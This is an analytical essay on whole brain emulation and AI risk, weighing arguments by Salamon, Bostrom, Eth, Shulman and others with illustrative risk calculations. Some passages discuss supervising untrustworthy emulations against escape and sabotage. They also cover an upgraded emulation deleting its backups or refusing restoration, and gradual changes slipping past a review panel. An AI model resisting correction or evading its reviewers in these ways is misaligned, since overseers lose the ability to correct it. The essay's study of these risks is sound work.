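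The argument is weaker when biology limits what the training can change. In their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues favour studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, then applying the results to larger brains. As an example, they cite Holler and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Here the training can aim at a property researchers have measured in real neurons. According to the essay, however, this recovers only one electrical property, and changes in gene activity and cell shape over hours or days would be much harder to infer.

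An emulation would probably still be recognisable as the person scanned if machine learning were used only to estimate the strength of a synapse, within the range seen in living tissue. Using it to invent the update rules, which govern how the emulation learns from experience, could turn that person into someone else. Researchers have the least data on update rules, so a project would be most tempted to use machine learning there, even though that is its most dangerous use.

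Another reader of the essay suggested that what makes people care about one another may be especially hard to copy. In this reader's theory, the cortex uses one fairly uniform learning method, while innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere, each with its own job. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, so the reader wants brain mapping to speed up the work. If the theory is right, a project could build an emulation that learns well long before it could build one that feels compassion. But the theory is contested, and human motives may be spread much more widely through the brain.

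A company or government that waited for a trustworthy copy could lose an enormous advantage to competitors. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warned that the first productive emulations might resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whose makers had gradually altered them to perform better. He proposed using these flawed emulations, under human supervision, to speed up research on trustworthy ones. Precautions against escape and sabotage would slow the work, but he thought the gain could still be large. His plan assumes that supervisors can recognise sabotage in brain research, and that leading projects will stop to replace emulations that already work. If the flawed emulations are conscious, the plan would also mean keeping damaged people in captivity to do the research.

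If other AI comes first, the plan may never be needed, and few companies would want low-quality emulations as workers. Someone might still use one to stand in for a particular person, such as a dead ruler.

### How an accurate copy could change

Even with perfect update rules, the engineer would change after the scan, because people change and an emulation that never did would be a worse copy. If she was scanned at 40 and ran at five times natural speed for ten years, she would live through another 50 years and have 90 years of experience, while her sister would have aged by ten years. She might no longer hold the opinions her employers had chosen her for, even if nothing had gone wrong.

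Her unusual circumstances could also change her. She has no biological body, she may meet copies of herself, and she knows that somebody can pause her. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in these conditions. If she ran at five times natural speed, a biological friend's ten-second answer would seem to take 50 seconds, and a letter that arrives in a day would seem to take five days. She could slow down to talk, but she would then fall behind colleagues who didn't. Her closest companions might end up being other emulations, or AI systems that her operator had chosen.

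Studies of isolated people give only a rough idea of what this would do to her. Many prisoners in solitary confinement become anxious or depressed, and some hallucinate or harm themselves. But they didn't choose to be there, they have little to do, and some were ill before they went in. People who spend a winter at an Antarctic base volunteer, pass a selection process and have colleagues and a purpose, and most cope. An emulation with friends and interesting work might be more like the Antarctic crew, while one alone in an empty virtual room would be more like the prisoner. Studies of either group tell us little about the effects of being isolated for 50 years or of never being able to go home.

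In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that minds become less flexible with experience, much as software becomes harder to change as programmers add to it. This would affect even a happy emulation, so he expects emulations to retire eventually and younger copies to take over their work.

On average, older people find it harder to learn new skills. But biological humans gain experience as their bodies age, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. If ageing neurons and blood vessels are the main cause, an emulation could omit that ageing and stay flexible for centuries. If Hanson is right, the engineer would become set in her ways after enough subjective years, however well her hardware worked. Both predictions are guesses, because nobody has observed a human mind with 200 years of experience.

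Either outcome could be dangerous in someone with power. A flexible ruler might drift away from the values that made people accept him, while an inflexible one would keep those values but might go on fighting a dispute that everyone else had forgotten.

Much of this would matter less for today's language models because their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. An AI that kept learning for years would raise similar problems, but its developer wouldn't have promised anyone that it was still a particular woman, and could usually replace it without ending a human life.

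### When an emulation changes itself

The engineer might also change herself deliberately. She could want to correct a mistake in her program, stop feeling lonely or keep up with much cleverer AI systems. The LessWrong essay suggests that an emulated person might also increase her intelligence to protect humanity from other AI. It describes the result as an AGI that is at least mostly aligned, meaning that it wants what humans want. According to the essay, though, she could damage her values by accident, or keep them through the changes and then be corrupted by power.

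An emulated person could accidentally change her character while trying to improve herself. Suppose she makes her synapses change more readily so that she can learn faster. New experiences might then overwrite old ones, and her attachment to friends she rarely sees could fade. Or she might reduce her capacity for distress so that she can work longer, when distress was part of what stopped her from hurting people. She might be delighted with the result in both cases. According to the memo, making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention than a minor chemical change, and the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design is controlled by engineers.

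Backups are the obvious safeguard. If an upgrade goes wrong, someone can restart the engineer from the file she saved beforehand. But somebody has to decide that it went wrong, and the upgraded engineer may disagree. If she controls the backup, she can delete it or refuse to use it. She could give the key to several friends before the upgrade, which would protect the file as long as she couldn't persuade them to give the key back. Restarting the old version also doesn't undo anything the new one has done.

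An emulated person could first test a change on a consenting copy of herself, as in Bostrom's proposal for a panel of unaltered copies. This would be a good way to catch seizures, confusion or sudden cruelty, but detecting slow effects would take a trial lasting years of the copy's life. The copy might also withdraw her consent. She may have agreed to let the unaltered copies restore her if they were worried, then decide after the upgrade that they are too limited to understand her.

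A series of small upgrades could get past the panel even if every member was honest. Suppose each upgrade makes the engineer a tenth of a standard deviation more ruthless, which is too little for anyone to notice. If the panel compares each version only with the one before, it might approve 20 in a row. An engineer who started out average would then be more ruthless than about 98 percent of people. The panel should compare every new version with the original as well, and include members who haven't accepted any of the upgrades.

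Outside reviewers would help because they wouldn't share the engineer's blind spots or any error in her update rules. They could insist on waiting periods and study how she treats people who can do nothing for her. But they couldn't read her values directly from billions of neurons, so, like Bostrom's panel, they might misjudge someone smarter than them.

Even honest reviewers with plenty of time would have no test to settle whether a change in the engineer's values meant that an upgrade had made her wiser or corrupted her. Rejecting every such change would rule out moral improvement, but accepting whatever the upgraded engineer endorses may mean approving almost anything. For a first upgrade, rejecting the change would be safer, even at the loss of some possible improvement, because she can always try again later from the same file.

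To enforce that decision, the reviewers would need control over her hardware or her keys. The same control would let them alter her themselves.

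## Whether pursuing emulation raises or lowers the risk from other AI

Many supporters of emulation accept the risk of a flawed or power-hungry copy because they expect AI built from scratch to be worse. If such an AI might kill everyone, they would rather the first AGI were a copy of a decent person. Critics reply that what researchers learn about the brain along the way could help others build dangerous AI sooner.

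### The case for getting emulation first

Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, begins with the argument that it is hard to build a powerful AI whose goals leave room for people. Values differ greatly even among animals, and an AI's could be stranger still. We would know more about an emulation's values, since it would want roughly what some human wants.

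In her abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Salamon points out that existing psychology would apply to emulations. A project could prepare years before anyone could run an emulation, by deciding whom to scan and designing institutions that gave emulations good reasons to behave.

Emulations might also give developers more time to make AI safe. Developers racing to build AI are tempted to skip safety work, but a leader far enough ahead has time to do it. Salamon imagines a leader with a four-year advantage, which she says the United States had with the nuclear bomb. If that leader gets emulation first and runs its emulated researchers at a thousand times natural speed, they could do 4,000 years of safety work in those four years.

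At five times natural speed, about the limit on present hardware, the same lead gives 20 subjective years instead of thousands, though that could still be very useful.

Speed would also change how emulated researchers worked. Faster chips would speed up their thinking too, so computers would never seem faster to them. To a researcher running at a hundred times natural speed, a week-long AI training run would seem to last almost two years. Salamon expects such people to rely more on theory and less on brute-force experiments, which should produce AI that its makers understand better. They could also monitor a later AI that biological humans were too slow to follow. This argument is weaker at five times natural speed too, because a researcher can easily wait what feels like five weeks for a result.

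People have continued to hope that emulation would reduce the risk from other AI. Salamon cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought that emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes a meeting in Berkeley of over sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders, including Shiu, Andregg and Zanichelli. The organisers wanted to know whether faster work on emulation could change the order in which the technologies arrive, so that software with human values would exist in time to reduce the danger from other AI.

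Salamon did not expect the world to stop at emulation, which she called "not a stable state". Emulated researchers could do whatever biological ones can, including build AGI, and do it faster. People would still have to face AI built from scratch, but she thought having emulations by then would probably improve their chances. She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation's three main inputs are hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of them would also speed up brain-inspired AI.

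### Bostrom's two objections

Research towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first, which Bostrom considers the least safe kind of AGI. This is one of two reasons he gave in *Superintelligence* for doubting that people should hurry towards emulation, according to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017). Because brain-inspired AI would borrow parts of the brain's design, it would be messier than an AI designed entirely by people, so engineers would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. It would also lack the compassion that a complete copy of a person might have.

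His other objection applies even if emulation comes first. AI built from scratch should eventually become more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's layout limits how far anyone can improve one. People would therefore have to survive the arrival of emulations and then of the more powerful AI. If AI built from scratch came first and went well, emulations arriving later would add little danger, since something stronger would already exist.

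This can be put as a formula. Let $e$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and $a'$ the chance that later AI causes one if people survive the emulations. Let $a$ be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a world without emulations. Getting emulation first is safer only if

$$e + (1 - e)\,a' < a$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.30 and $e$ is 0.10. Then $a'$ has to be below about 0.22, so emulations would have to cut the later risk by about a quarter to offset the risk they bring. If emulated researchers halved the later risk to 0.15, the total would be about 0.24, compared with 0.30 without emulations.

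The danger from brain-inspired AI can reverse that result. Suppose a push for emulation has a chance $q$ of producing brain-inspired AI first, and that this carries a risk $b$. The total risk is then

$$q\,b + (1 - q)\left[e + (1 - e)\,a'\right]$$

With $q$ at 0.5, $b$ at 0.40 and $a'$ still at 0.15, the total is about 0.32, so the push slightly raises the risk. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time and keeps the risk without a push at 0.30.

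| Assumption | Total risk with the push |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.32 |
| Brain-inspired AI comes first one time in four ($q$ = 0.25) | 0.28 |
| Brain-inspired AI is no riskier than AI built from scratch ($b$ = 0.30) | 0.27 |
| Emulations bring half the risk ($e$ = 0.05) | 0.30 |
| Emulated researchers help only a little ($a'$ = 0.25) | 0.36 |

Small changes in these guesses decide whether the push is worthwhile, and nobody has a good way to measure any of them. The value of $b$ should also be reconsidered. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, it was easier to picture AI built from scratch as something its makers had designed and could understand. Developers train today's language models rather than designing them in detail, and can't explain most of what goes on inside them. If such models are the alternative, messiness is a weaker reason to fear brain-inspired AI in particular.

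### Eth's three paths and the neural probes

Eth compares AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation. He prefers that emulation arrive first, provided that pursuing it doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive before it. He plots the expected safety of an AGI against how closely it resembles a human brain. Safety falls at first, as borrowing from the brain makes the system messier, then climbs steeply as the copy becomes complete enough to include human values. The curve is based on his judgement rather than measurements. It also treats resemblance as a single quantity, although an AI might copy how people learn without copying what makes them kind.

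Eth responds to Bostrom's argument about two transitions by arguing that the first would be fairly safe. He notes that billions of beings with human-level intelligence already exist and none has taken over the world. He adds that psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. An emulation would also improve itself slowly because the brain is so messy, so people would probably have time to stop a dangerous one. The comparison with existing people is the weakest of these points, because they don't all share one person's aims, but a group of copies of one person might.

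He also expects emulations to make later AI safer, especially if people choose intelligent and ethical candidates to scan. Some plans for safe AI depend on humans judging its behaviour, and fast emulations could supply far more judgements per day. However, a project would get far more judgements for its money by hiring people, based on the costs in the 2026 memo. Eth concedes that the competitive economy Hanson describes could also make AI less safe, by favouring profitable emulations and pushing companies to neglect safeguards.

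Eth proposes developing nanoscale neural probes. Large numbers of these devices, which nobody has yet built, would sit in living brain tissue and record activity within single synapses. He doubts that anyone will emulate a person without them, because neurons process information in structures too small for any scanner that works on a living brain. Brain-inspired AI needs only general principles, so probes should help it less. Far more people work on neuroscience than on probes, and he thinks funders could achieve more by speeding up the probes than by trying to slow the rest of neuroscience.

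Probes might also help brain-inspired AI to overtake AI built from scratch. Eth replies that emulation and brain-inspired AI will probably arrive close together, and that a small speed-up is most likely to change the order of technologies that are due at about the same time. Suppose brain-inspired AI is due in 2060 and emulation in 2062, and probes bring those dates forward to 2057 and 2056, so that emulation arrives first. The change in order would matter a great deal if AI built from scratch were due in 2080. But if AI built from scratch were due in 2040, it would arrive before both, with or without the probes.

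Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes a route to emulation that combines scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth strongly doubts that this route would capture enough detail. But probes that recorded synapses in a living brain could also show how those synapses change as the brain learns, and the rules governing those changes are probably what AI developers would most like to copy from the brain.

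### Why partial emulations would come first

The 2026 LessWrong essay against emulation research develops the worry about brain-inspired AI in much more detail. The essayist thinks a true human emulation would be enormously helpful and worth its risks, but sees danger in the knowledge researchers would have to gather before they could make one.

Some of the brain's workings are far harder to study than others, so researchers will learn to copy the easier ones long before the rest. At each stage they will have a partial emulation, which wouldn't have to talk or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as one, since it might contain the rules by which the neuron learns.

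The project is still far from its goal if its partial emulations aren't powerful. AI developers will want to use any that are powerful, and they have the staff, computers and software to do so. The essayist concludes that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would do harm, and that a project making real progress is much more likely to stall in that range than to finish. The argument assumes that faster AI progress makes human extinction more likely, which many people in the AI industry would dispute.

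One reader objected that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The essayist replied that somebody else could enlarge the mouse's emulated cortex many times and train it like any other neural network. If a careful project emulated larger and larger animals on the way to a human, each would make better raw material for this. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would respond well to such training.

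The essayist also sees a problem with the idea that emulations could rescue people from other AI. To do that, they would need an ability that other AI lacked. The project would have put that ability into a computer before it had a complete, trustworthy person to use it, and others could take it at that point.

This argument is strong against anyone who expects emulations to outthink other AI, but weaker against Salamon's hope that emulated researchers would be valuable because people can trust them. A trusted researcher could be useful without being cleverer than the AI she was checking, and AI developers couldn't extract her trustworthiness from a half-finished copy of her.

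At a Carboncopies workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, raised the concern that incomplete copies might also be dangerous because they could be very capable without being quite human (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). If giving up part of an emulation's humanity made it more capable, somebody might deliberately leave it that way.

### A company that wants the parts

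The essayist's main example of demand for parts of the brain is the start-up Flourish. It raised $500 million in 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to build brain-inspired AI models that need much less power than today's language models. It claims a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain.

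RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays a report in Wired, describes Flourish's plans. The company is buying electron microscopes and studying cortical columns, which it regards as the basic computing units of the cortex. Building a full analogue of the human brain is a task for the next seven to ten years, but Flourish is already designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. This system would let AI models keep learning while people use them. Flourish is also negotiating with a chip maker about putting its algorithms into mobile processors.

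Investors will fund work on copying parts of the brain long before anyone can copy a whole one. Some supporters of emulation welcome borrowing the brain's methods for other uses. Schons, for example, describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's solutions to computing problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

Flourish is weaker evidence that parts borrowed from the brain would make AI much more capable. Its hippocampus-like memory is still a design, and may turn out no better than methods engineers invent without studying the brain. Flourish is also gathering its own data rather than taking it from an emulation project. If companies like Flourish will find the brain's learning rules anyway, emulation research would reveal less that is new. The essayist accepts that this could justify a race to complete an emulation, but only if another group had already worked out the dangerous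 algorithms and had not yet built a dangerous AI with them.

### Copying without understanding, and working in secret

The essayist grants that a project could logically avoid the problem by copying the brain without learning how it works, but thinks this would fail in practice. With a scanner that recorded every atom, the project could run the whole brain as a physical simulation and never extract an algorithm. If the simulation failed, the team could disband and publish nothing. But the essayist argues that simulating every atom would take far too much computing power, so the team would have to simplify, and to do that it would need to know which details matter. It would also have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and a method that can copy the whole cortex can also copy a small part of it.

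Omitting the update rules would also keep the dangerous knowledge out of the program, but the essayist argues that the resulting frozen emulation would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds and about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have.

The project could instead work in secret until it had a complete emulation. The essayist doubts that such a large and difficult effort could go years without leaks. People change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. The Manhattan Project, which gave the United States the four-year lead Salamon mentions, operated under wartime secrecy, but spies still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union. A much smaller team might keep its secrets better but would probably be too small to emulate a person.

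### Three replies

At the 2019 workshop, Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, disputed the premise that progress towards an emulation brings knowledge that AI developers can use. Wiley reports their conclusion that emulation research might not help AI research very much. Emulation depends mainly on reproducing low-level processes in neurons, which people could do without understanding the algorithms those processes carry out.

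One of the essay's readers supported this by pointing out that researchers can inspect every number inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks. A perfect copy of a brain could be just as hard to understand. But this doesn't remove the worry about people enlarging and retraining a copied piece of cortex, since AI developers are used to improving systems they don't understand. Koene himself had opened the workshop by warning that emulation research might reveal the insight that makes superintelligent AI possible.

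Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, disputes a different premise, that partial knowledge of the brain helps to build AI more than it helps to make AI safe. In 2023 he argued for mapping connectomes, based on the theory that the cortex does the learning, while compassion and other innate drives come from separate groups of neurons.

The cortex is the part of the brain that AI developers would want to understand, but Byrnes expects a whole-brain map to add little to what they could already learn about it. Tens of thousands of papers describe the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS project has already mapped a piece of it. A connectome also shows the brain at a single moment, while understanding the cortex depends on knowing how it changes. The map would be much more useful for finding the circuits behind human kindness. Developers can build a powerful AI without those circuits,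 so he thinks nobody will work out how they function in time unless people concerned about safety pay for the research.

The essayist finds this slightly persuasive but worries that a published connectome would make partial emulations easier to build. People have often claimed that their work speeds up AI a little and safety a lot, with bad results, and funders have been poor at telling which of them were right. Byrnes replied that past failures are a reason to examine such claims sceptically, but that somebody still has to examine them. His reply is the stronger argument, because rejecting every such claim would also mean rejecting most work on AI safety. However, his case depends heavily on his theory of the brain and covers only the mapping. He largely agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation.

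The third reply is about how much emulation research would speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo, puts the effect of a $100 million investment at about a day. The estimate multiplies two fractions:

$$\text{speed-up} = F_1 \times F_2 \times 1\text{ year}$$

Here $F_1$ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and $F_2$ is the investment as a share of annual world spending on the relevant neuroscience. With central guesses of 3 percent and 7 percent, the result is 0.8 days, and the low and high guesses give 0.2 and 4 days. The number of years until AGI doesn't appear in the formula because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the $100 million a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then.

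The 3 percent figure is based partly on the history of AI. The memo lists 20 important advances in AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two: the original idea of a neural network, in 1958, and convolutional networks for recognising images, in 1989. Neuroscience had no influence on thirteen of the others, including the transformer design that modern language models use. The memo also considers a more dramatic assumption, a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that brings AI forward by five years. That raises $F_1$ to 10 percent and the speed-up to between two and three days.

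These figures make it hard to believe that a modest grant for brain mapping would noticeably hasten dangerous AI, but they are less reassuring about a project that succeeds. The essayist explains the poor historical record by saying that neuroscience has made too little progress to give AI developers much to use. A team close to emulating a person would know far more than anyone who contributed to those 20 advances, and it would spend much more. At the memo's rate, $10 billion would speed up AI by about 80 days, although the formula is hardly reliable for a project several times larger than the whole field's yearly budget.

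### If strong AI comes first

These arguments matter less if AI built from scratch arrives long before emulation, as most people who compare the two expect. Suppose AI built from scratch comes first in 19 cases out of 20, whatever emulation researchers do. In the illustrative calculation, the push for emulation raised the total risk from 0.30 to about 0.32. If the push affects the risk in only one case out of 20, the increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The possible benefit shrinks in the same proportion.

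Salamon's emulated researchers would then arrive too late to design the first AGI. They might still help people keep up with it, but Tallinn doubted at the 2019 workshop that this was practical. He compared it to helping horses compete with cars. The memo also rejects using an emulation as a working example of human values from which AI could learn. Language models already capture a great deal about what people value, and researchers can interview people, which doesn't require killing them to scan their brains.

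Salamon mentioned the possibility of using a partly controlled AGI to create emulations, who would then help design something more advanced. By the memo's estimate, this would take at least six months after AGI arrives even if nearly everything went right, and more realistically over a year, because scanning and mouse tests would still take time. If companies kept improving their AI during that year, the emulations would already be far behind it when they first ran. The makers would also need to check that the AI hadn't altered the emulations.

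An international pause in AI development would give emulation time to catch up. One reader of the essay argued that once governments had banned AGI research, funding emulation would be the safest thing they could do. The essayist replied that emulation research is itself AGI research. Its discoveries could help someone break the ban with a small project that inspectors would struggle to find, whereas large training runs are easier to detect.

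Both are partly right, and much depends on when the pause begins. If it begins before anyone has built a strong AI, the brain's learning methods may be what a cheat needs to build one. If it begins afterwards, cheats already have a powerful design to copy, and partial emulations would probably add less to the danger. Governments could also supervise the last stage of the work fairly easily if an emulation really needed 20,000 chips, because inspectors could find a data centre of that size.

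This doesn't make emulation research a good investment now. The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, since AI would later redo most of the work. Those days matter only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If a pause has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulations take $T$ months to build and the investment saves $\Delta$ months, the chance that it makes the difference is about

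$$h\,\Delta\,\exp(-hT)$$

With $T$ at 12 months, this is at most about 0.9 percent. The memo uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. It puts the chance of the world both agreeing to a pause and having a real use for emulations at 1 percent, and assumes that getting them in time would in that case cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these figures mean the $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million.

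This benefit is so small that the harm from speeding up AI by a day could outweigh it, though the memo treats the speed-up as negligible. If delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, seven times the investment's benefit. The two effects would balance only if a year's delay lowered the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. People who fear AI enough to want emulations as a safeguard probably think a year's delay would lower it by more than that.
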